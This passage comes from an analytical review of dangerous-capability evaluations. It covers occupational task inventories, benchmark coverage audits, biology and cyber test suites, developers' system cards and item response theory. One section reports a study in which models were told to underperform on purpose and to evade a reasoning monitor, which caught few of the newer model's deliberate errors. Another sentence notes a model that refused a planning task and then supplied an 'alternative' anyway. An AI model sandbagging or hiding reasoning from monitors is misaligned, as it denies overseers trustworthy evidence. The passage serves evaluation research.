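| Troubleshooting | 902 | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Record-keeping | 882 | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Teaching | 814 | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Carrying out procedures | 735 | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Representation | 615 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Coordination | 603 | 4.8% | 8.7% |
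| Creative production | 543 | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Making or installing things | 505 | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| Appraisal | 453 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Advising | 403 | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Investigation | 377 | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Emergency response | 212 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-study | 186 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Rule enforcement | 30 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The activities fit both catalogues, but their shares differ a great deal between the two. If evaluators used these shares as weights, a suite that tested only troubleshooting would have 7.2% coverage with O*NET and 2.1% with ESCO. Hua and colleagues attribute such differences to what the catalogues count. O*NET lists tasks, so it has many separate entries for fixing particular things, while ESCO lists skills that people can use in different jobs. Neither share measures how much troubleshooting matters in a biological threat model.

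The activities are more useful for stating what a score is evidence for. Hua and colleagues want benchmark designers to name the activity a benchmark represents, describe the setting, including the materials and tools provided, and identify the product being scored. They apply this to a case from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on 44 occupations, in which a system creates a tool for assessing the risk of giving grants to different applicants. They conclude that a good result is evidence of inspection and design under fixed instructions. It provides little evidence about running a grants programme, because nobody used the tool to review an application.

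The same approach works for TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's set of questions about failed experiments. The activity is troubleshooting, in a setting where the model has the full protocol and a description of what went wrong. According to Hua and colleagues, the product should include a diagnosis, the evidence for it, a remedy and a check that the problem has gone. OpenAI's questions ask for the diagnosis and the remedy, but nobody repeats the experiment to check that the remedy works. A high score therefore supports the claim that a model can diagnose failures on paper, which is narrower than the claim that it can get experiments to work.

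Evaluators can also ask practitioners what their work involves. OpenAI organised LifeSciBench, its life sciences benchmark, around seven workflows drawn from a survey of scientists. A survey of one field can go into more detail than O*NET's short statements. But scientists describing their own work are unlikely to mention steps that only a weapons project would need, so a suite based on their answers would probably leave those steps out, as O*NET does.

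### Predicting which tasks an AI system can do

Even a good test suite leaves most of an inventory's tasks untested. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by estimating how well AI systems would do on each task without testing them on it. They base these estimates on ratings, text matching and profiles of a system's underlying abilities.

The simplest method is to ask people. Shao and colleagues recruited 52 AI experts to rate how fully current AI could do each of 844 O*NET tasks on a five-point scale, with at least two experts rating each task. They also asked 1,500 workers how much help they wanted with their own tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.539 on what AI could do and 0.511 on how much human involvement a task would need. Both figures are moderate. Experts who agree can still be wrong, and no one tested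 their predictions by giving the tasks to an AI system.

Other researchers use language models as the raters, which is cheaper. Both kinds of ratings become outdated as AI systems improve. Dual-use tasks would also be hard to rate well, because few people both know what makes a laboratory procedure difficult and follow AI closely.

Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada (2025), in *AI-OCI*, match texts instead. Their AI Occupational Capability Index compares 338 descriptions of what AI can do with about 19,281 tasks from an earlier release of O*NET. They got the descriptions by prompting AI models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They convert all the texts into embeddings and sort the AI capabilities into 48 clusters. For each task, they find the closest cluster and then the most similar capability in it. That similarity is the task's score, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks:

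occupation's score = (sum of its tasks' highest similarities) / (number of tasks)

An invented occupation with three tasks that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 would get 0.4. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada intend the index to show what percentage of an occupation AI can do or improve. But a score of 0.4 means only that descriptions of the job are somewhat similar to descriptions of AI, not that AI can do 40% of the job. A system may be described as able to plan complex projects, and so match a task that consists of planning them, even if it plans badly. The method also depends on how accurately AI models describe AI's abilities, because the descriptions of AI came from those models.

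The comparisons used to validate the index do not resolve this, and none of them involves an AI system doing a task. The index correlates at 0.624 with an established measure of occupations' exposure to AI, at 0.639 with a measure based on GPT-4, and at 0.78 with average wages when occupations are sorted into 20 groups. But Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada chose their embedding model partly for its correlation with the first measure, so some of the agreement is built in. The index correlates slightly negatively with three other measures, which use synthetic surveys to forecast AI's effects over one, five and ten years.

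Text matching might be more useful to dual-use evaluators as a search tool than as a measure of danger. They could match O*NET statements with the tasks in an expert inventory of a harmful project, then have people read the closest pairs. Checking a network for weaknesses would look almost identical in such a search whether or not the owner had given permission. This similarity is a flaw in a measure of danger, but it would help evaluators find the legitimate counterpart of a harmful task.

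Capability profiles are the most elaborate of the three methods. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) describes systems and tasks in terms of the same mental abilities, such as language, planning and memory. Two AI models rated 19,535 existing benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability they require. A statistical model then estimates a system's level in each ability from the questions it gets right and wrong. The researchers started with 18 abilities, dropped two because the AI raters disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight groups.

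The model compares the system's level in an ability with the level that a question demands. The difference is called the margin. Suppose a question demands level 2 in language and level 3 in planning, and a system has level 5 in language but only level 1 in planning. Its margins are 3 and −2. A simple average of the two is 0.5, which would give the system about a 62% chance of answering correctly if everything else is neutral. Prunty and colleagues use an average that gives more weight to the weakest ability:

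z = −log[(e⁻³ + e²) / 2] ≈ −1.3

This lowers the chance to about 21%, which seems more realistic for a question that needs both abilities.

The researchers surveyed people in six kinds of work about what their tasks require, and used answers from 410 of them. Each respondent chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 general activities, different from Hua and colleagues' list. For each chosen activity, respondents selected five abilities and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability levels, weighted by these points.

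This last step loses some information about weaknesses. If language and planning have equal weight, the system in the example scores (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, the same as a second system with level 3 in both abilities. On the question above, however, the first system has a 21% chance of success and the second has a 59% chance. Evaluators can change a setting so that weak abilities count for more, but the score still doesn't account for the task's difficulty. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and present suitability as a way to compare systems and choose what to try out, not as a probability of success.

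The researchers validated the two halves of the method separately. First, they simulated 20 AI systems with known abilities and checked whether the statistical model could recover those abilities from the systems' answers. It recovered them well, with correlations of 0.92 for the pattern of strengths and weaknesses and 0.98 for the overall level. But the simulation and the analysis used the same assumptions about how abilities combine, so this result shows only that the calculation works if those assumptions are true. Second, they compared employees of partner companies with people recruited online and found that both groups gave the abilities very similar weights. People can agree on the weights and still overlook abilities that they use without noticing.

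When the researchers applied the method to six systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. Most activities seemed to need roughly the same abilities, so the ranking hardly changed across activities. This makes the method less useful for finding a particular dangerous task that AI has made easier. The questions also involved little tool use or long-term planning, both of which matter in a cyberattack, and the researchers tested AI models without scaffolding.

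None of these three methods has been validated by comparing its predictions with how AI systems perform on the real tasks, so none can replace a test. They are better suited to deciding what to test first. An evaluator could reasonably start by building tests for the tasks that experts rate as feasible and that matter in a threat model.

### A test item for vulnerability assessment

According to *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, the vulnerability analysis work role has 96 statements in the framework's April 2026 version. The role belongs to a category that includes finding, assessing and correcting weaknesses in computer systems. A simplified example of a task is reviewing the known weaknesses in an organisation's systems and recommending which to fix first.

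An evaluator could turn this into an item about an invented medical supplier. The AI system receives a list of the company's 12 machines, what each one does, and the weaknesses a security check found. The company can fix only three machines this month. The system has to choose them, give a reason for each, and say what further information might change its choices. To test judgement, the evaluator includes a weakness that sounds severe but affects an isolated machine that hardly anyone uses.

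Three experienced analysts first answer the question and agree on an answer key. The AI system gets one point for each correct choice and one for each sound reason, for a maximum of six. The question about further information is not scored, but graders record the answer because a system that never asks for more may be overconfident.

An intruder with a similar list of weaknesses would also need to judge which ones matter when deciding where to attack, although the best one to attack is not always the one a defender would repair first. A high score would therefore be a reason to test related skills, but poor evidence that the system could carry out an attack, because the item leaves out most of the work an attack requires.

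| Part of the real work | What the item does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the machines and their weaknesses | Provides a complete list | Whether the system could make the list itself |
| Checking that each weakness is real | Presents all of them as confirmed | Whether false alarms would mislead it |
| Dealing with old or contradictory records | Provides short, consistent ones | Whether it would cope with a real company's records |
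| Using security software | Allows only a written answer | Whether tools would make it better or introduce errors |
| Persuading colleagues to make the repairs | Ends with the recommendation | Whether its advice would be followed |
| Using a weakness and avoiding detection, for an intruder | Includes nothing | Whether the system could help with the attack itself |

The item also does not measure uplift, because public databases already rate the severity of many known weaknesses and a novice could use them to make some good choices without AI. Measuring what the AI system adds would require a trial with novices. A low score would be only mildly reassuring, because an intruder with enough time might try every weakness on the list instead of choosing among them.

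The NICE Framework lists legitimate tasks, which the evaluator then has to connect to misuse. The O*NET suites described above also cover ordinary work, so they too provide only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. A result on one of their tasks is relevant only if a harmful project in a threat model requires the same skill.

### Where job descriptions fall short

Neither list has an entry for criminal work. Some harmful tasks have an obvious legitimate counterpart, as the credit analyst example shows, but others do not. For example, the weaponisation tasks in the experts' bacterial inventory would be hard to find in descriptions of civilian jobs. An evaluator who relied on O*NET alone could cover much of the preparation for a harmful project but miss the steps that make it harmful.

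Importance ratings have much the same weakness as employment figures, because they reflect what matters to the people doing the job. In the survey by Prunty and colleagues, problem solving had the highest average importance, at 2.04, while coding had only 0.38, largely because few respondents write code. If evaluators used these figures as weights, coding would count for less than a fifth as much as problem solving. That may be right for deciding where an ordinary company should try out AI, but in a study of cyberattacks it would give very little weight to a central skill.

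Task statements also contain little information about tools, documents and working conditions, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. O*NET separately lists the software used in different occupations, which helps, but test designers still have to provide working versions. Somerstep and colleagues found that the services they could connect to their agents covered at most 33% of the types of software in O*NET. A missing tool can make an agent look less capable than it is.

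Dividing tasks by occupation is another problem, because a harmful project can draw on several occupations. An extortion scheme might need a security tester to get in, a data analyst to sort the stolen files, a credit analyst to estimate what the victim can pay and a writer to draft the demand. People with different skills usually have to find each other and cooperate, while a single AI system can attempt all four jobs. The scenarios Somerstep and colleagues built combine tasks only within an occupation, so they would not test whether a system can pass the results of one job on to the next. Evaluators could fix this by choosing one task from each relevant job and linking them in the order they would occur under a threat model.

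Despite these problems, occupational lists have some advantages over the inventories that experts write from threat models. They are public, so anyone can check a claim about coverage, whereas most outsiders cannot see the full list of tasks for bacterial weapons. Their publishers also keep them up to date. In April 2026, NIST added a supply-chain role, merged several duplicate statements and removed others that were too vague, such as one about skill in allocating resources. Most research groups do not have the money or staff to maintain a list for years after publishing it.

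The more important advantage is that the people who write these lists are not trying to imagine attackers, so they omit different tasks than security specialists do. When North Korean workers used Claude to do technology jobs under false identities, they were doing work that O*NET already described but most cyber suites did not cover. An evaluator searching the database for tasks that could be valuable to a hostile government might have noticed software development long before Anthropic reported the case.

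Someone still has to recognise the danger in a description that sounds innocent, but that is easier than thinking of the task from scratch. Reading all 18,796 statements is also feasible. At one minute each, it would take one person about 313 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. At least two people should read each statement, preferably with different backgrounds, because their judgements will differ. The security experts who graded the *CyberDualEval* tasks sometimes disagreed about what was risky, even though they had far more detail than a sentence from a job description.

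## What existing suites test, according to audits and developers' reports

Inventories list what evaluators could test. Researchers have studied what existing suites cover by sorting the questions in well-known benchmarks by topic and comparing the evaluations that developers publish alongside their models.

### An audit of six general benchmarks

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models that pose systemic risks, meaning severe threats to health, safety, democracy or the environment across the Union. A Code of Practice turns these duties into commitments. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the Code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for developers to evaluate. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The propensities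 include bias and a tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

The researchers wanted to know how many questions in popular benchmarks relate to this list. They chose five benchmarks that appeared in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions from experts. The six contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU and 30% from BBQ.

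Labelling that many questions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used an AI model. Experts and three AI models first labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most, with chance-corrected scores of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, giving some questions several labels.

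| Capability in the EU Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| CBRN | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
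| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Propensities were far more common. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Many of these questions are only loosely related to the label. For instance, a wrong answer to a factual question in MMLU counts as a hallucination, although the error may simply reflect missing knowledge. Most of the 9,502 questions on images and other media are plain text that mentions a diagram or picture. Excluding all 9,502 leaves only 2,194 capability labels.

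These six are general benchmarks, and the researchers left out specialised suites, so the audit does not show that developers fail to test for cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities. Prandi and colleagues found in the company documents that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, none of which is in the collection. The researchers acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations but argue that these cannot serve as public evidence of compliance. That is fair, but it does not apply to specialised tests whose results companies publish.

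The counts for rare topics are also less certain than they look, because the experts' sample was too small to check them. If Gemini's labels are right, there is only about a 10% chance that the sample includes any of the 31 cyber questions, and about a 5% chance that it includes any of the 17 CBRN questions. The agreement scores are therefore almost no evidence of Gemini's accuracy on these topics. Gemini could also have missed many such questions. Even if the experts found no cyber questions among the 317 they labelled from MMLU, the true share could still be almost 1%, or more than 1,000 questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to matter. They may well be right about AI systems that copy themselves, which few exams ask about, but their check cannot establish it.

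Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, the same number it labelled as testing hallucination. The researchers conclude that the exam gives the tendency toward harmful use a very high priority, but it seems more likely that Gemini misapplied the label to difficult academic questions.

This matters because the researchers link the Code's capabilities and propensities to four broad risks. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. Of the 3,396 questions behind the CBRN figure, more than half are the doubtful ones about harmful use, and only 17 carry the CBRN label itself.

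These percentages are shares of the questions, whereas coverage as defined at the start is a share of the tasks. If the Code's 13 capabilities are the inventory and one question is enough to cover a capability, the six benchmarks cover 10 of 13, or 77%. Both kinds of figure are poor guides to danger. A share of questions would fall if somebody added 100,000 history questions, even though the tests for dangerous tasks would be unchanged. The 77% counts autonomy as fully covered because of five questions.

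### The biology tests that developers share

Developers look for dangerous skills mainly with specialised tests. In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published some, but it found no published information on such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The last four may have run tests privately or published results since.

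Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three sets recurred most often:

- the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which SecureBio asks how to fix problems in virology experiments
- parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks that includes ProtocolQA
- parts of WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge

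Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative than the other two. VCT's questions draw on practical knowledge that virologists seldom write down, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The scoring also makes it hard to succeed by guessing. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a system gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Guessing true or false at random for each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

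An attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol used in ProtocolQA, and better scoring would not fix this weakness. Epoch AI thinks WMDP often resembles a science quiz.

By mid-2025, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated, but VCT was not. Human scores are no longer a very useful baseline for VCT, however. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any of the human experts who had taken the test.

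None of these tests measures physical skills. A question set cannot show whether someone can handle cells without contaminating them, and the uplift trials that developers had published by then were also mostly text-based. Epoch AI also found that the evaluations barely tested whether a person could get access to a suitable laboratory or set one up, which virologists describe as expensive and hard to do unnoticed.

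Epoch AI did not regard these gaps as decisive, since experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters and many people already have access to laboratories. It concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made the possibility hard to dismiss. For that reason, it largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

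Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model reports ten kinds of CBRN evaluation, including trials in which people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, attempts to get around DNA suppliers' checks, and red teaming by experts. Epoch AI counted four biological evaluations for OpenAI's models at the time, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's list is longer, but readers often could not interpret the results, which limits its value as evidence. In the acquisition trial, for example, people with only the internet averaged 25%, and Anthropic set one threshold for concern at five times that baseline. The threshold would be 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and the card did not give the scale.

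Developers rarely run each other's private tests, so the main way to compare models from different companies is by their scores on the shared question sets, most of which are saturated.

### One suite, twelve models

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the same tests on 12 commercial models from four model families. They use multiple-choice questions to measure scientific knowledge, conversations with an automated attacker to measure how well a model resists pressure, and open questions to measure how usable its answers would be to someone with harmful aims. The main study covers chemistry and biology.

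Knowledge and resistance were quite separate. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly identical knowledge scores, but their resistance scores differed by about 30 points on a 100-point scale. A suite that measured only knowledge would have missed this difference.

Jin and colleagues also compare their framework with earlier benchmarks and suites on how they measure and report, but not on which tasks they cover. The six criteria include whether a suite tests several dimensions of danger, whether anyone checked the AI model that does the grading, and whether the results come with a measure of uncertainty. Nearly all the suites have public code or data. Of the earlier suites, only HELM, a broad suite of language tests, and ToolEmu, which simulates the tools that agents use, estimate the uncertainty of models' scores. WMDP meets none of the criteria except public data. Since the researchers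 chose the criteria and their own framework meets all six at least in part, the comparison is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

The suite's developers report that 304 of its 3,773 knowledge questions, or 8%, concern a specific hazard. The rest cover ordinary science that someone would need to know first. Biology has thinner coverage than chemistry. Chemistry accounts for 265 of the 304 hazard questions, and biology for the other 39, or 2% of the 1,938 biology questions.

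The general science questions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.93. Most models did somewhat worse on the hazardous questions, by up to 7.3 percentage points. The model in first place changed from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the gap between them was too small to mean much. This is mild evidence that general science questions can replace hazardous ones for ranking models. However, the 12 models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible science test would rank models with such different abilities roughly correctly. The result does not show whether a model can do a particular dangerous task.

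The researchers sorted the suite's material into 18 kinds of capability. Seven of these appear in the conversations but not in the open questions, so the suite measures a model's resistance on those seven topics but not how usable its answers would be.

GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, graded the open answers an average of 18.4 points more dangerous than three human experts did. It ranked the answers in a broadly similar order to the experts', so the researchers use its grades only to compare models.

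Some models often returned empty replies, probably because a filter on the company's servers removed the text. Three Claude models did this in 68% to 79% of conversation turns. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as successful resistance, which makes sense for a study of what customers can get from a service, but a capability evaluation would need to test the model without the filter.

The cyber tests are only a pilot, which ran three older models on 16 attack scenarios and 75 multiple-choice questions. All three models answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so the questions leave almost no room to measure improvement in newer models.

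### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ties its biology tests to two levels of danger. At the High level, a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. At the Critical level, it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one, or carry out the whole process without people.

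OpenAI believes that a main bottleneck for novices is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting. It therefore uses four troubleshooting and practical-knowledge tests for the High level and compares the results with thresholds based on human experts.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
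| ProtocolQA with open answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the 60-question test depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI reports 63%, based on 38 correct answers, and an upper limit of 90%, which also counts 16 refusals or incomplete answers as correct. SecureBio usually leaves refusals out, so it would report 86%, or 38 of the 44 questions that Astra fully answered. Astra would reach the threshold if it knew the answers to ten of the other 16 questions, which seems likely given how well it did on the rest. But if it refused mainly the hardest questions, 86% overstates how much it knows.

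ProtocolQA is the only test on which Astra stayed below the threshold even with refusals counted as correct. This is odd because the test uses well-known published protocols, while Astra did better than most experts on the unpublished ones in TroubleshootingBench. The multiple-choice version also belongs to a collection that Epoch AI had called largely saturated 15 months earlier. Writing an answer is clearly harder than choosing one. Graders may also reject a sensible repair because it differs from the answer key, and this could be more common when the error was planted.

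As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High. It thinks the 60-question test and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring both. A test can be saturated at scores well below 100%, for instance if the remaining questions are ambiguous.

Retiring them would change the suite's coverage as well as its difficulty. Of the 646 questions in the four tests, 586 (91%) belong to tests that cover only laboratory troubleshooting. The other 60 span all five stages that OpenAI uses to describe the creation of a biological threat. Without those 60, the High level would have no question set that covers all five stages. That might be acceptable if laboratory skill is the main bottleneck, but a reader who saw only the scores in the next card would not notice the loss.

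OpenAI has replaced two of its three earlier tests for the Critical level and now has four. In these tests, a model predicts, for example, how changes to a gene or protein affect its function, and OpenAI compares the predictions with laboratory results. In one test, the model studies 5,000 examples and then ranks 1,100 new variants of a virus shell used to deliver genes. When necessary, OpenAI tests a version of the model without refusal training. It found no result above the Critical threshold.

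OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as two of the bottlenecks at this level. All four tests concern design. The card's overview also has no chemistry test, although the category is called "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI says that biological threats could be more severe and that it uses the biology results as indicators for both, so the overview gives only indirect evidence of whether Astra could help with a chemical weapon.

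OpenAI considers Astra Critical only in cyber, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives some of the published results second-hand. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version dated June to August 2026, which shows how quickly a cyber test can lose its value. It also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 88% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a system can work out what a program does without its source code. According to noze, the highest cyber scores came from a version without the safeguards that customers encounter. That version is the right one for a capability evaluation, but its scores are a poor guide to what an ordinary user can get. These benchmarks appear to concentrate on software flaws, so they would not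 fill the gaps in tests of evasion, fraud or judging the value of stolen data.

### When a model could hide what it can do

Every score in the card reflects the model's ability only if the model tried. To test what could happen otherwise, OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on 400 WMDP questions. Both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used a second AI system to monitor the reasoning the models wrote before answering for signs of deliberate errors. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

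Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back in the real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch a model that secretly underperformed. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models, whose written reasoning revealed when they were underperforming on purpose. High scores are unaffected, since a model can't raise its score by underperforming.

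UK AISI's contribution to the card addresses the same problem with four tests of how well people could monitor Astra through its written reasoning. In one, Astra had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. It could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while the limit for Sol was problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. In another, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. UK AISI had too little time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitoring in practice.

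### Outside evaluators and other system cards

SecureBio had eight days in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Besides VCT, it ran question sets on basic molecular biology, on work with especially dangerous pathogens, and on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken them except one, who had answered only two questions, both from their own field.

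SecureBio's suite is broader than the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level, because it includes the agent tests ABC-Bench and ABLE. ABLE has one planning task and eight practical ones along a single route to designing a protein. Three scientists also spent about 22 hours talking to the models. One scientist asked GPT-5.5 to propose follow-up experiments to an existing study, and the model's suggestions largely matched work that had been done but not yet published. This ability would be hard to measure with an ordinary test because the task has no single correct answer.

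The assessment also shows that correcting for refusals can overstate or understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the questions about dangerous pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of them, and the few it answered may have been the easiest. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then helped anyway. It declined the ABLE planning task in every run but earned points by describing an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. Leaving out such runs would understate the help GPT-5.5 gave, though counting them as full successes would overstate it.

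SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. It concluded that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning, even though it usually gave only general answers to risky questions.

A company may also release a model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some biology and cyber tasks. A capability evaluation of the underlying model applies to both, but refusals have to be tested separately for each.

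Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its assessment by comparing the model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. Evaluators can use such a comparison to decide how much new testing to do, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task. The comparison is most convincing if it also holds for each bottleneck.

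The table brings together the main assessments. The last column gives the limits that the evaluators themselves acknowledged.

| Assessment | Domain | Types of task | Format | Does it state what was not tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra, High level | Biology, also used as an indicator for chemistry | Troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge | Multiple choice and open answers | Partly: results are a lower bound, and laboratory trials could change the conclusion |
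| OpenAI, Astra, Critical level | Biology, also used as an indicator for chemistry | Predicting biological behaviour | Predictions compared with laboratory data | Partly: OpenAI plans to cover more routes to harm |
| UK AISI, in OpenAI's card | Monitoring the model | Solving problems without written reasoning, controlling that reasoning | Tests without agents | Yes: no completed tests of agents, and no direct test of evasion |
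| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Biology | Troubleshooting, specialist knowledge, DNA and protein design | Question sets, agent tasks and conversations | Yes: no systematic attempt to get around safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN, mainly biology | Planning, virology, design, getting around suppliers' checks | Question sets, longer tasks, trials with people and red teaming | Partly: Anthropic was unsure how measured uplift would translate into real uplift |
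| Jin and colleagues, 12 models | Chemistry and biology, with a cyber pilot | Scientific knowledge, resisting pressure, giving usable harmful answers | Multiple choice, conversations and open answers | Yes: no long agent tasks or physical work |

None of these statements lists the tasks that went untested. UK AISI comes closest because it names a kind of test that it meant to complete but did not. Almost any evaluation's results are a lower bound, so saying this does not show readers which part of a harm pathway nobody examined. Jin and colleagues did more than most by counting their questions under each kind of capability, which required labelling the questions but no new tests.

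### What official guidance asks for

Under the EU Code, as Prandi and colleagues describe it, developers should identify risks before and during development, assess their likelihood and severity, reduce them, watch for new ones after release and report serious incidents. The Code's list of capabilities and propensities is not exhaustive, so a developer that tested everything on it could still miss something relevant. The researchers mention no minimum number of tests per capability and no share of the list that counts as enough.

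The Code also names the four broad risks without formally linking them to the 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Anyone calculating coverage of a risk has to decide which capabilities and propensities belong to it, and that choice can largely determine the result. The figure of 88.2% for harmful manipulation depends on counting questions about hallucination and bias. Counting only the 642 questions labelled as testing manipulation, persuasion or deception would have given a figure of 0.3% for the same six benchmarks.

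NIST's draft guideline on misuse comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST housed. Like the Code as described here, the draft gives no percentage for coverage. In it, the institute asks developers to justify their list of threats, so they must at least have thought about coverage and be able to defend it.

A company could meet a numerical minimum with very little testing, by writing one simple question for each of the Code's 13 capabilities and claiming 100% coverage. A single CBRN question would then count as covering every task in the bacterial inventory and many others. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for a range of evidence, such as red teaming and monitoring of models in use, and not rely too heavily on benchmarks. Regulators could also require each system card to name the inventory behind its tests, list untested tasks by broad category, and explain why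 the developer dropped any tests since the previous card. Developers already have most of this information, and publishing it at that level of detail would help an attacker very little.

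## Statistical studies of what test items measure

A system card lists the tests a developer ran, but it seldom shows how much each question contributed to the result. A question that every recent model answers correctly still counts towards coverage, although it no longer distinguishes between models. Researchers can find such questions by studying which models answered which questions correctly. The usual method is item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams taken by people.

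### Difficulty, discrimination and information

The two-parameter version of IRT gives the probability P that a system answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing the item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. When a is high, systems slightly below the difficulty usually fail and systems slightly above it usually pass.

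Researchers estimate θ, a and b from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each system and a column for each item. A program finds the values that best fit the table. Researchers usually set the scale so that the systems in the study have an average ability of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A difficulty of 2 therefore means that an item is hard for those particular systems.

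An item's information is a measure of how much one answer narrows the uncertainty about θ:

information = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information when the system is as likely to pass as to fail, because a predictable answer adds almost nothing. The table gives the figures for an item with a = 1.5.

| System's ability minus item's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed to equal one matched item |
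|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.006 | About 100 |

An item that is four units too hard carries as little information as one that is four units too easy. A test's total information is the sum across its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total. Sixteen matched items carry 9 units of information, which gives a standard error of about 0.33. Reaching the same precision would take more than 1,600 of the items in the bottom row.

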